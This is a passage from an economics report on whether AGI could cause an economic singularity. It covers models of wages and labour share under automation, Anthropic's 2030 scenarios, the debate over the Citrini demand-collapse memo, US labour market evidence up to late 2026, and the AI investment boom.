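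AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so its value would keep rising. Eventually it would be worth automating, however much computing power that took. Some supplementary work may stay with people for ever, because it never becomes valuable enough to automate.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, an hour of labour is worth exactly the computing power it saves. If all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, output is

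$$Y = p\,(Q + cL)$$

where $p$ is the output from one more unit of computing power. The wage and the labour share follow directly:

$$w = p\,c, \qquad s_L = \frac{cL}{Q + cL}$$

Suppose it takes 4 units of computing power to replace an hour of human work, and each unit produces 10 dollars' worth of output. The wage is then 40 dollars an hour. If people supply 100 hours and there are 600 units of computing power, labour receives 40 per cent of income. With ten times as much computing power, labour's share drops to about 6 per cent, but the wage is still 40 dollars. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would do so.

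Better software need not lower this wage, because in this model it depends on how hard a worker is to copy compared with everyone else. If AI came to need half as much computing power for every kind of work, $c$ would halve but $p$ would double, leaving the wage unchanged. If the saving applied only to accounting, however, accountants' pay would fall by about half.

Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. Eight billion brains would therefore have far more computing power than the world's machines. If the machines' computing power kept doubling every seven months, as the stock of AI chips has done since 2022, it would match that of all human brains in roughly 10 to 13 years, and labour's share of income would then be about half. This calculation assumes that AGI already exists.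 It also assumes that copying a person's work takes as much computing as running a brain, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does research, growth is

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The economy-wide evidence described earlier, a $\phi$ of −2, corresponds to a $\beta$ of 3. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year, output grows by 40 per cent. Growth would be explosive by this report's definition, but it would not keep accelerating, and Restrepo concludes that AGI need not lead to a singularity.

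That conclusion depends on an assumption about investment. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy does not build chips any faster. If owners instead spent a constant share of output on adding computing power, higher output would buy more of it, which would raise output further and speed up research. With both production and research automated, output would then become infinite at a finite date, as in most of the models Trammell and Korinek survey. Restrepo's results on wages are more robust than the result on growth because they require only that computing power becomes very plentiful.

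The transition in the model can also be smooth or rough. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and workers move gradually to other tasks. Pay may dip for some skills, but total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but software is scarce, each breakthrough can eliminate a job almost at once. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn very high wages for a while, then lose that premium abruptly when the last of those tasks is automated.

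### Why wages might collapse

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so if they work in the AI economy instead, their work must be worth at least as much there. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is much more pessimistic. In its model, wages can rise forever if there are always more complex tasks that machines have not mastered, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in new machines.

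A simplified version of their model shows how the two results fit together. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be 1. As long as machines are cheaper than people at those tasks, the wage is

$$w = \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Wages in the table are relative to an economy without machines, where a worker earns 1. Each worker has machinery that would do the work of ten people if it could do every task. In the last column, each worker has three times as much machinery.

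| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage | Wage with three times the machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.9 | 60% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 40% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 20% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 10% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation has two opposite effects on the wage. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. If the stock of machines is fixed, the second effect is larger once machines can do a little more than half of the tasks, so further automation lowers the wage. But if the stock triples while the share of tasks automated rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the wage rises from 3.0 to 5.0. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once all tasks are automated, adding machines no longer raises the wage.

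The final wage of 1.0 is what workers would earn with no machines, and Restrepo's proof guarantees no more than that. The economy "before AGI" in that proof has no computing power and uses only labour. Workers today have computers, factories and lorries, and much of their pay comes from being needed to run them. A group that withdrew into a zone without AI would have to match what the AI economy would pay to rent such equipment. Restrepo acknowledges a similar problem with other scarce inputs. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone could not carry on as before, though the total income from wages and land would still rise.

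Wages could recover after a collapse. Korinek and Suh find that automating research can raise the return to every input, including labour. In the example, the wage would return to 3.0 once better technology had tripled the value of everyone's work, which would take about 12 years at 10 per cent growth a year. Until then, workers would be worse off unless they also owned some of the machines.

### Three scenarios for 2030

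The Anthropic scenarios stop well short of full automation. Korinek and colleagues separate "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62 per cent of American employment) from all others. They assume no rapid advances in robotics, so AI can affect only the first group in their model. The scenarios differ mainly in the assumed abilities and use of AI by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

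| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
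| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of the economy's tasks, about half of all cognitive work. Wages in other jobs rise so much because demand for building, care and repair work grows as the economy gets richer, while workers in those jobs have become relatively scarce. Displaced office workers cannot easily fill the gap. In normal times, cognitive workers' searches for jobs outside cognitive work are only 17 per cent as effective as their searches within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 4 per cent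 in the extreme scenario, because many people would be looking at once for jobs that may not exist yet. If robots improved quickly, or people could retrain more easily, electricians and nursing assistants would gain much less.

The unemployment figure also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages move halfway to the level at which everyone would find work, but economists have no agreed estimate of this speed. If wages adjusted at once, 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wage would be 42 per cent below its path without AI. If wages took about seven years to move halfway, 24 per cent would be unemployed, and the wage would be 3 per cent above that path. Low unemployment in the coming years would therefore be poor evidence that AI was not harming cognitive workers.

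In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's abilities and use are growing. The scenarios differ little until after 2027.

### Who gains and who loses

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), because the average wage is 9.7 per cent higher but about 8 per cent fewer people have work.

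This near-balance is partly an accident of one assumption about machines. To a first approximation, the change in the average wage is

$$\Delta w \approx x\,a - \frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta r$$

where $x$ is the share of tasks AI does, $a$ is the cost saving on each in logarithms, and $\Delta r$ is the rise in the cost of renting machinery. In the substantial scenario, the first term is 0.12 × 0.45, or a gain of about 5 per cent. But firms also compete for data centres and equipment, which raises the rent by nearly 5 per cent and reduces the wage gain to about 2 per cent.

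Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent higher rent attracts 3 per cent more capital. If it attracted only 1 per cent more, labour's share in the extreme scenario would fall to 41 per cent of a smaller GDP, and total labour income would be about 17 per cent lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged rent, labour income would be about 17 per cent higher. So even for a given path of AI progress, the model does not settle whether workers as a group would gain or lose. It shows more clearly that faster investment in machines is good for wages as long as the economy still needs people.

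Cognitive workers lose either wages or jobs, and in the extreme scenario they lose both. Their combined pay falls by 31 per cent, a loss equal to about 9 per cent of GDP in 2030. Workers in other jobs gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, and owners of capital receive 81 per cent more than they would have without AI. Many people are both workers and owners, but ownership is far more concentrated than income. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient, where 0 is complete equality and 1 is complete inequality, of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for holdings of public shares.

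In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes from the same numbers that labour income need not fall when labour's share does, and that growth makes it affordable to compensate those who lose. Tabarrok reran the model over ten years and found that only the modest scenario required a transfer to keep workers as a group from losing. Much of the adjustment over that period could also happen without retraining, for example if accountants retire and young people who might have replaced them become nurses.

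The ten-year result needs caution. Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robots, and by 2036 robots might be competing for the jobs whose rising pay accounts for the favourable total. Tabarrok also cites cases of large compensation, such as American unemployment benefits of about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020. These cases show that a government can pay out large sums quickly, but cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would need several times as much every year.

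Workers could be harder to compensate for their losses in a smaller, less productive wave of automation. Korinek and colleagues combine scarce capital with the substantial scenario's level of AI and the extreme scenario's disruption. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI would take 84 per cent of the gain.

### Could lost wages make demand collapse?

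None of these results includes the possibility that laid-off workers spend less, so that other people lose their jobs too. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, is based on that possibility. The firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies replace office staff with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The former staff spend less, so companies that sell to consumers cut costs by buying AI too. By 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Citrini Research calls the machines' output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

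Anthropic's extreme scenario has even higher unemployment, yet output booms, so job losses alone do not produce Citrini's crisis. Like Martin Ford's argument about mass markets, the crisis also requires workers' lost pay to go unspent. One of the memo's own examples shows why this is doubtful. A company that used to spend 100 million dollars a year on staff and 5 million on AI now spends 70 million and 20 million. Staff have lost 30 million, but AI suppliers have gained 15 million, and the company can keep the other 15 million as profit or pass it on in lower prices.

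Suppose workers spend 95 per cent of their income and the people who gain spend 65 per cent, as in the earlier example of saving. Consumption then falls by 9 million dollars. Total demand holds up if investment rises by the same amount, and in Citrini's scenario technology companies are still spending 150 to 200 billion dollars a quarter on data centres. Albrecht's main objection, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, is that the scenario needs consumer spending to collapse while investment booms, and Citrini doesn't reconcile the two.

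According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trading firm argued that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and none of the income from capital gets spent. That goes too far, because a temporary fall in investment could be enough to cause a recession. Citadel's point about computing costs is stronger. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, which would raise its price, and firms would keep people wherever AI became more expensive than they are. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the loop that the memo describes as having "no natural brake", and would make the transition more like the gradual version in Restrepo's model.

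People might also run out of things they want to buy. The essay on Imas's blog, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a collapse where most people lack money and the rich already have all they want, so firms cut production and investment. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there is not, because rapid progress would bring new goods that people were eager to buy. This is plausible for owners as a group, though a few billionaires may take a long time to spend what millions of workers used to spend each month.

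The best defence of Citrini's scenario is the argument about debt. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, argues that lower prices would let other people spend more, offsetting the cuts by those who lost out. The one exception he allows is if the losers carry so much debt that they have to cut spending by much more than the winners increase it. Krugman sees no evidence for this, but Citrini's memo relies on it heavily. In the memo, well-paid professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, which are part of a 13-trillion-dollar market, and software companies default on private loans. Such a financial crisis could do serious damage for several years, but it would be a crisis of bad loans and would not show that an automated economy must permanently lack customers.

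Historical evidence supports the fear of stagnant wages more than the fear of collapsing demand. According to Lichtenberg, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the scenario to the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British wages stagnated while output per person kept rising.

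## What labour market data show so far

If AI were starting to replace workers on the scale an economic singularity requires, the effects would probably appear in the statistics in stages. Hiring would fall first, in the occupations whose tasks AI does best, because leaving a vacancy unfilled is cheaper and less painful than dismissing someone. Employment and pay in those occupations would fall next, as people left and firms didn't replace them. Overall unemployment would rise last, once displaced workers could no longer find other jobs. In late 2026, American data show weak hiring and falling employment in jobs exposed to AI among people in their early twenties, but no matching fall in pay and no rise in overall unemployment.

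### Low unemployment and weak hiring

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent, its lowest since January 2025, according to Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). The job loss means little by itself because it is well below the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts that threshold at about 122,000 jobs in its release for October.

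The losses also did not fall mainly on jobs that AI threatens. Hotels, restaurants and bars cut more than 26,000 jobs, and couriers and messengers cut 22,000. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which is smaller and includes software publishing and the news media, did lose 33,000 jobs between August and October. Among graduates aged 25 and over, unemployment was 2.6 per cent in October, far below the 17.9 per cent for cognitive workers in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030.

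The fall in unemployment over the past year is less reassuring than it looks. The table combines official figures with figures from J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). The last two rows are approximate.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
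| People in work | 163.7 million | 163.6 million |

Employment hardly changed. Unemployment fell because the labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. If all of them had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would now be 4.6 per cent. But many probably retired or left the country. The Associated Press attributes the shortage of workers to President Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of the baby boomers, and reports that some economists think the country may need almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Part of the drop may also be statistical, since the Bureau updates its population estimates every January.

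Unemployment can also stay low while hiring is weak if firms dismiss few people. When the flows into and out of unemployment balance, the rate is

$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

where $s$ is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and $f$ is the share of unemployed people who find work. Suppose $s$ is 1 per cent and $f$ is 24 per cent. Unemployment is then 4 per cent, and the average search lasts about four months. If both rates fall by a third, unemployment is still 4 per cent, but the average search lasts more than six months. People with jobs may notice nothing, while someone leaving university faces a much harder market.

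The United States seems to be in roughly this position. The economist Heather Long calls it a "low hire, low fire" situation (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). In October more than a quarter of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

Pay growth is weak too. Average hourly wages rose by 3.0 per cent over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less on average than a year earlier. This average covers waiters as well as programmers, so economists need to compare occupations to detect an effect of AI.

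### How economists measure exposure to AI

Most studies rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could help with or do. The most widely used score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O\*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes. It counts half if the model would need additional software to achieve that. For an occupation with $N$ equally weighted tasks, of which $N_1$ are in the first group and $N_2$ in the second, the score is

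$$\beta = \frac{N_1 + 0.5\,N_2}{N}$$

An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 of them in the first group and 6 in the second, scores 0.55. A high score does not mean the job is in danger. If accountants can finish an audit in half the time, their firm might employ fewer accountants or sell more audits.

Other measures use records of how people use AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026), by two Anthropic economists, introduced "observed exposure", which is based partly on conversations with Claude. Observed exposure can differ greatly from theoretical exposure. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 per cent and observed exposure is 33 per cent, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*.

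Some of that gap is work that AI could do but firms have not yet given it, and some may be work that the theoretical ratings wrongly count as easy. Usage records are also biased because they reflect one company's customers, and they go out of date as people find new uses. At the Harvard forum in September, McCrory said that in about half of American jobs, people already used Claude for a quarter of the tasks, 赵 reports. McCrory gave as one reason for the absence of mass unemployment that Anthropic had found no occupation in which Claude automated every task.

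A more serious problem with nearly all the measures is that exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and many require a degree. Under Eloundou and colleagues' score, graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Anything else that hurts graduates or office work can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of harm. The three Stanford economists updated the paper in August. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, and its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

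Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It rose by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap for experienced workers in the same occupations. A collapse in demand for accounting or software is therefore an unlikely explanation, because people in their forties should then have lost jobs too. Overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

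The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs after 2022. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. This pattern matches the first stage of the scenario. The data only partly show the second stage, because employment has fallen but base pay has not fallen noticeably relative to other jobs. However, the pay records leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in some exposed occupations.

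The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use at once. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. More collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers and went with slightly faster employment growth among those over 40. A general slump in office work would not easily explain this pattern, so it is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

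### How well other data agree

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the difference was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

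In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may have taken office jobs in hospitals and schools instead. If so, the ADP figures overstate the loss to young people as a group. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also accounts for some of the difference.

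Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker version of the same pattern. Unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations most exposed to AI, but people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in them at a rate about 14 per cent lower relative to unexposed occupations. The difference was barely statistically significant. Some young people may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers, and surveys often misrecord job changes. Anthropic, which published the study, sells AI, but the study reports evidence of possible harm, and its unemployment data agree with the official figures.

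Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker analysed government payroll records in 2026 and also found fewer young people entering exposed industries. In California, researchers using unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so the effect may go beyond slower hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no rise in layoffs in the ADP records.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole workforce instead. Its researchers measured how far the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. A standard way to do this is the dissimilarity index,

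$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_{i,t} - p_{i,0}\right|$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is occupation $i$'s share of all employment at date $t$ and $p_{i,0}$ is its share at the start. If 1 per cent of all workers moved from shrinking occupations to growing ones, the index would rise by 1 percentage point. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers describe a labour market that had been broadly stable over 33 months. They did find the occupations of recent graduates diverging a little more from those of older graduates, but Fortune (2025) reports that this could equally reflect other trends in the labour market.

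The Yale and ADP results conflict less than the headlines suggest. In the ADP sample, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would amount to at most about 1.2 per cent of employment (0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10). A change of that size over more than three years would be hard to see in a country's occupational mix. The Yale study rules out rapid displacement across the economy up to the summer of 2025, but it could easily have missed weaker employment among young workers in exposed occupations.

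### Other possible causes

Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and hiring usually slows when borrowing gets more expensive. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high rates and inflation in explaining the latest slowdown. But construction and other occupations that suffer most from high rates tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this and for other differences between occupations:

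| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, though the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists accepted that rates affect overall employment but argued that they do not explain well why entry-level hiring in particular is weak.

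Remote work also explains little here, but Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found a much larger role for it using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Remote work could matter if managers hesitate to train beginners they rarely meet.

Education is the strongest rival explanation for the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation removes half of it, and after all three adjustments the remainder is not statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge taught in textbooks. If that is how AI harms graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which a decline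 in the quality of degrees cannot easily explain.

Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. But the timing weakens the case that AI is the cause. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points above its pre-pandemic level by mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and relative employment has since fallen another 17 points. On average, it was falling by about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release.

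Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction after a hiring boom should have stopped once employment returned to normal. This is a good argument that a temporary correction isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker against a longer-running shift away from junior office staff that began before generative AI, because such a shift would produce the same kind of steady decline.

Immigration probably explains little of the gap, although it strongly affects the national totals. Lower immigration slows job growth by reducing the number of workers, even if demand for labour does not fall. But immigrants who would have worked in construction, restaurants or cleaning do not compete much with young software developers. Their absence should, if anything, have held back employment in the less exposed jobs and narrowed the gap.

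A general hiring slowdown could hurt young people even without AI. In a 2026 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that the business cycle explains young workers' difficulties, because people entering the labour market depend most on new hiring. Occupations exposed to AI might suffer more because their workers often start after university, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that starting age does not fully explain the difference.

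### Firms that use AI, in Denmark and elsewhere

Danish records make it possible to check whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring, which comparisons between occupations cannot show. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers.

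Researchers compared changes in earnings and hours for people who used chatbots with changes for similar people who did not. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than non-users whose employers did not encourage them. A simple comparison of earnings could make that gap look like an effect of AI, but the same gap existed before ChatGPT. By December 2024 chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

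Early-career employment had also declined in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, less than a quarter.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. That doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ, because a large gap had already opened in the American payroll data by then. Firms may also have cut entry-level hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they were using it yet. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss this, since both might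 hire less. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause, along with wider economic conditions.

AI did change people's work. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, when their employers did nothing to promote it, compared with about 17 per cent when employers did. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but they were too few to affect the average, and people often change jobs for higher pay anyway.

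Evidence from company surveys is similar. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, a team that includes central bank economists, which found that many firms had adopted generative AI but had so far seen little effect on employment.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

American employers announced more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades, according to MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles the count, found that employers attributed about 31,000 of that month's layoffs to AI, and about 48,000 over the first ten months of the year. MIT FutureTech warns that it is too soon to know how many of these layoffs AI caused, despite what companies say publicly.

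A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, has a reason to present layoffs as a move into AI, because investors may then reward the company for looking modern instead of worrying about its prospects. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI, so AI causes those layoffs even though it has not taken over anyone's work.

The announced layoffs are also small compared with ordinary turnover. In October 2026, about 3.2 million Americans were unemployed because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Unemployment fell over the year after the October 2025 announcements, so most of the people affected either found other work or stopped looking. Counts of what companies say about their layoffs are much weaker evidence than payroll records, which at least show who has left.

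### Early singularity or ordinary change

The weakness in entry-level hiring fits both accounts. A technology about to replace most workers would probably start with the routine tasks that beginners do, but so would one that only changed how offices train and organise staff. Both accounts also fit the finding that the decline is worst where people hand tasks over to AI.

Other findings fit ordinary technological change better. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have kept their jobs, and Danish workers have taken on new tasks and sometimes moved to better-paid occupations. Earlier waves of computing also eliminated some tasks and created others without causing lasting mass unemployment.

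The gap for young workers has not visibly widened faster as AI has improved. It reached 15 per cent in the first 32 months after ChatGPT's release, or between 5 and 6 points a year, then grew by 4 points over the next 11 months, a slightly slower rate. AI's abilities improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, so the gap should have widened faster and faster if they translated directly into displacement. Slow adoption could hide an acceleration for a while.

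No evidence up to December 2026 points uniquely to a singularity. The evidence is strong that mass replacement of workers is not already under way, but much weaker that it won't begin in the 2030s. In models with bottlenecks, people remain valuable until machines can do nearly all the essential tasks, and even Anthropic's three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. The most useful early warning would be falling employment among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, because neither a shortage of entry-level openings nor poorly prepared graduates would explain it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure, so it could show such a fall well before the national unemployment rate was affected.

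## Whether the investment boom points to a singularity

Unlike the labour figures, which show what AI had done by late 2026, investment shows what companies expect it to do next, because a firm builds a data centre hoping to sell its output. Five American firms do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

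| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| The same without Oracle, $ billion | 150 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 985 |
| Five firms, share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Five firms, share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The figures for 2026 come mostly from company forecasts. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures themselves because no company had published a forecast for that year. The percentages are approximate because they compare the firms' worldwide spending, including Amazon's spending on warehouses, with the American economy alone.

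By October the forecasts for 2026 had risen. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts third-quarter spending by the four firms other than Oracle at more than 210 billion dollars, 84 per cent above a year earlier. The four now expect to spend between 720 and 740 billion in 2026. If Oracle spends the 65 billion that Wachter and Wachter assume, the five-firm total will be about 800 billion. The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars that year, close to the 985 billion in the table.

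The AI boom is already well past the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American GDP. Wachter and Wachter consider railways the closest parallel. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and output per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910. That rise is only 1.7 per cent a year, so an enormous building boom can be worthwhile even if growth stays ordinary.

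### How a data centre enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and then taking out the part that paid for foreign goods:

$$Y = C + I + G + X - M$$

Here $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Suppose a company spends 100 million dollars on a data centre, including 60 million on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by 100 million and imports by 60 million, so GDP rises by 40 million, the value of the American work.

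Subtracting imports in the GDP calculation only cancels out imported chips already counted as investment. It doesn't mean that imports reduce output, though reports often give that impression. For example, *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, cites analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment "took away" about 1.5 percentage points of American growth in the third quarter of 2026. But if companies had not bought the equipment, investment would have been lower by about the same amount.

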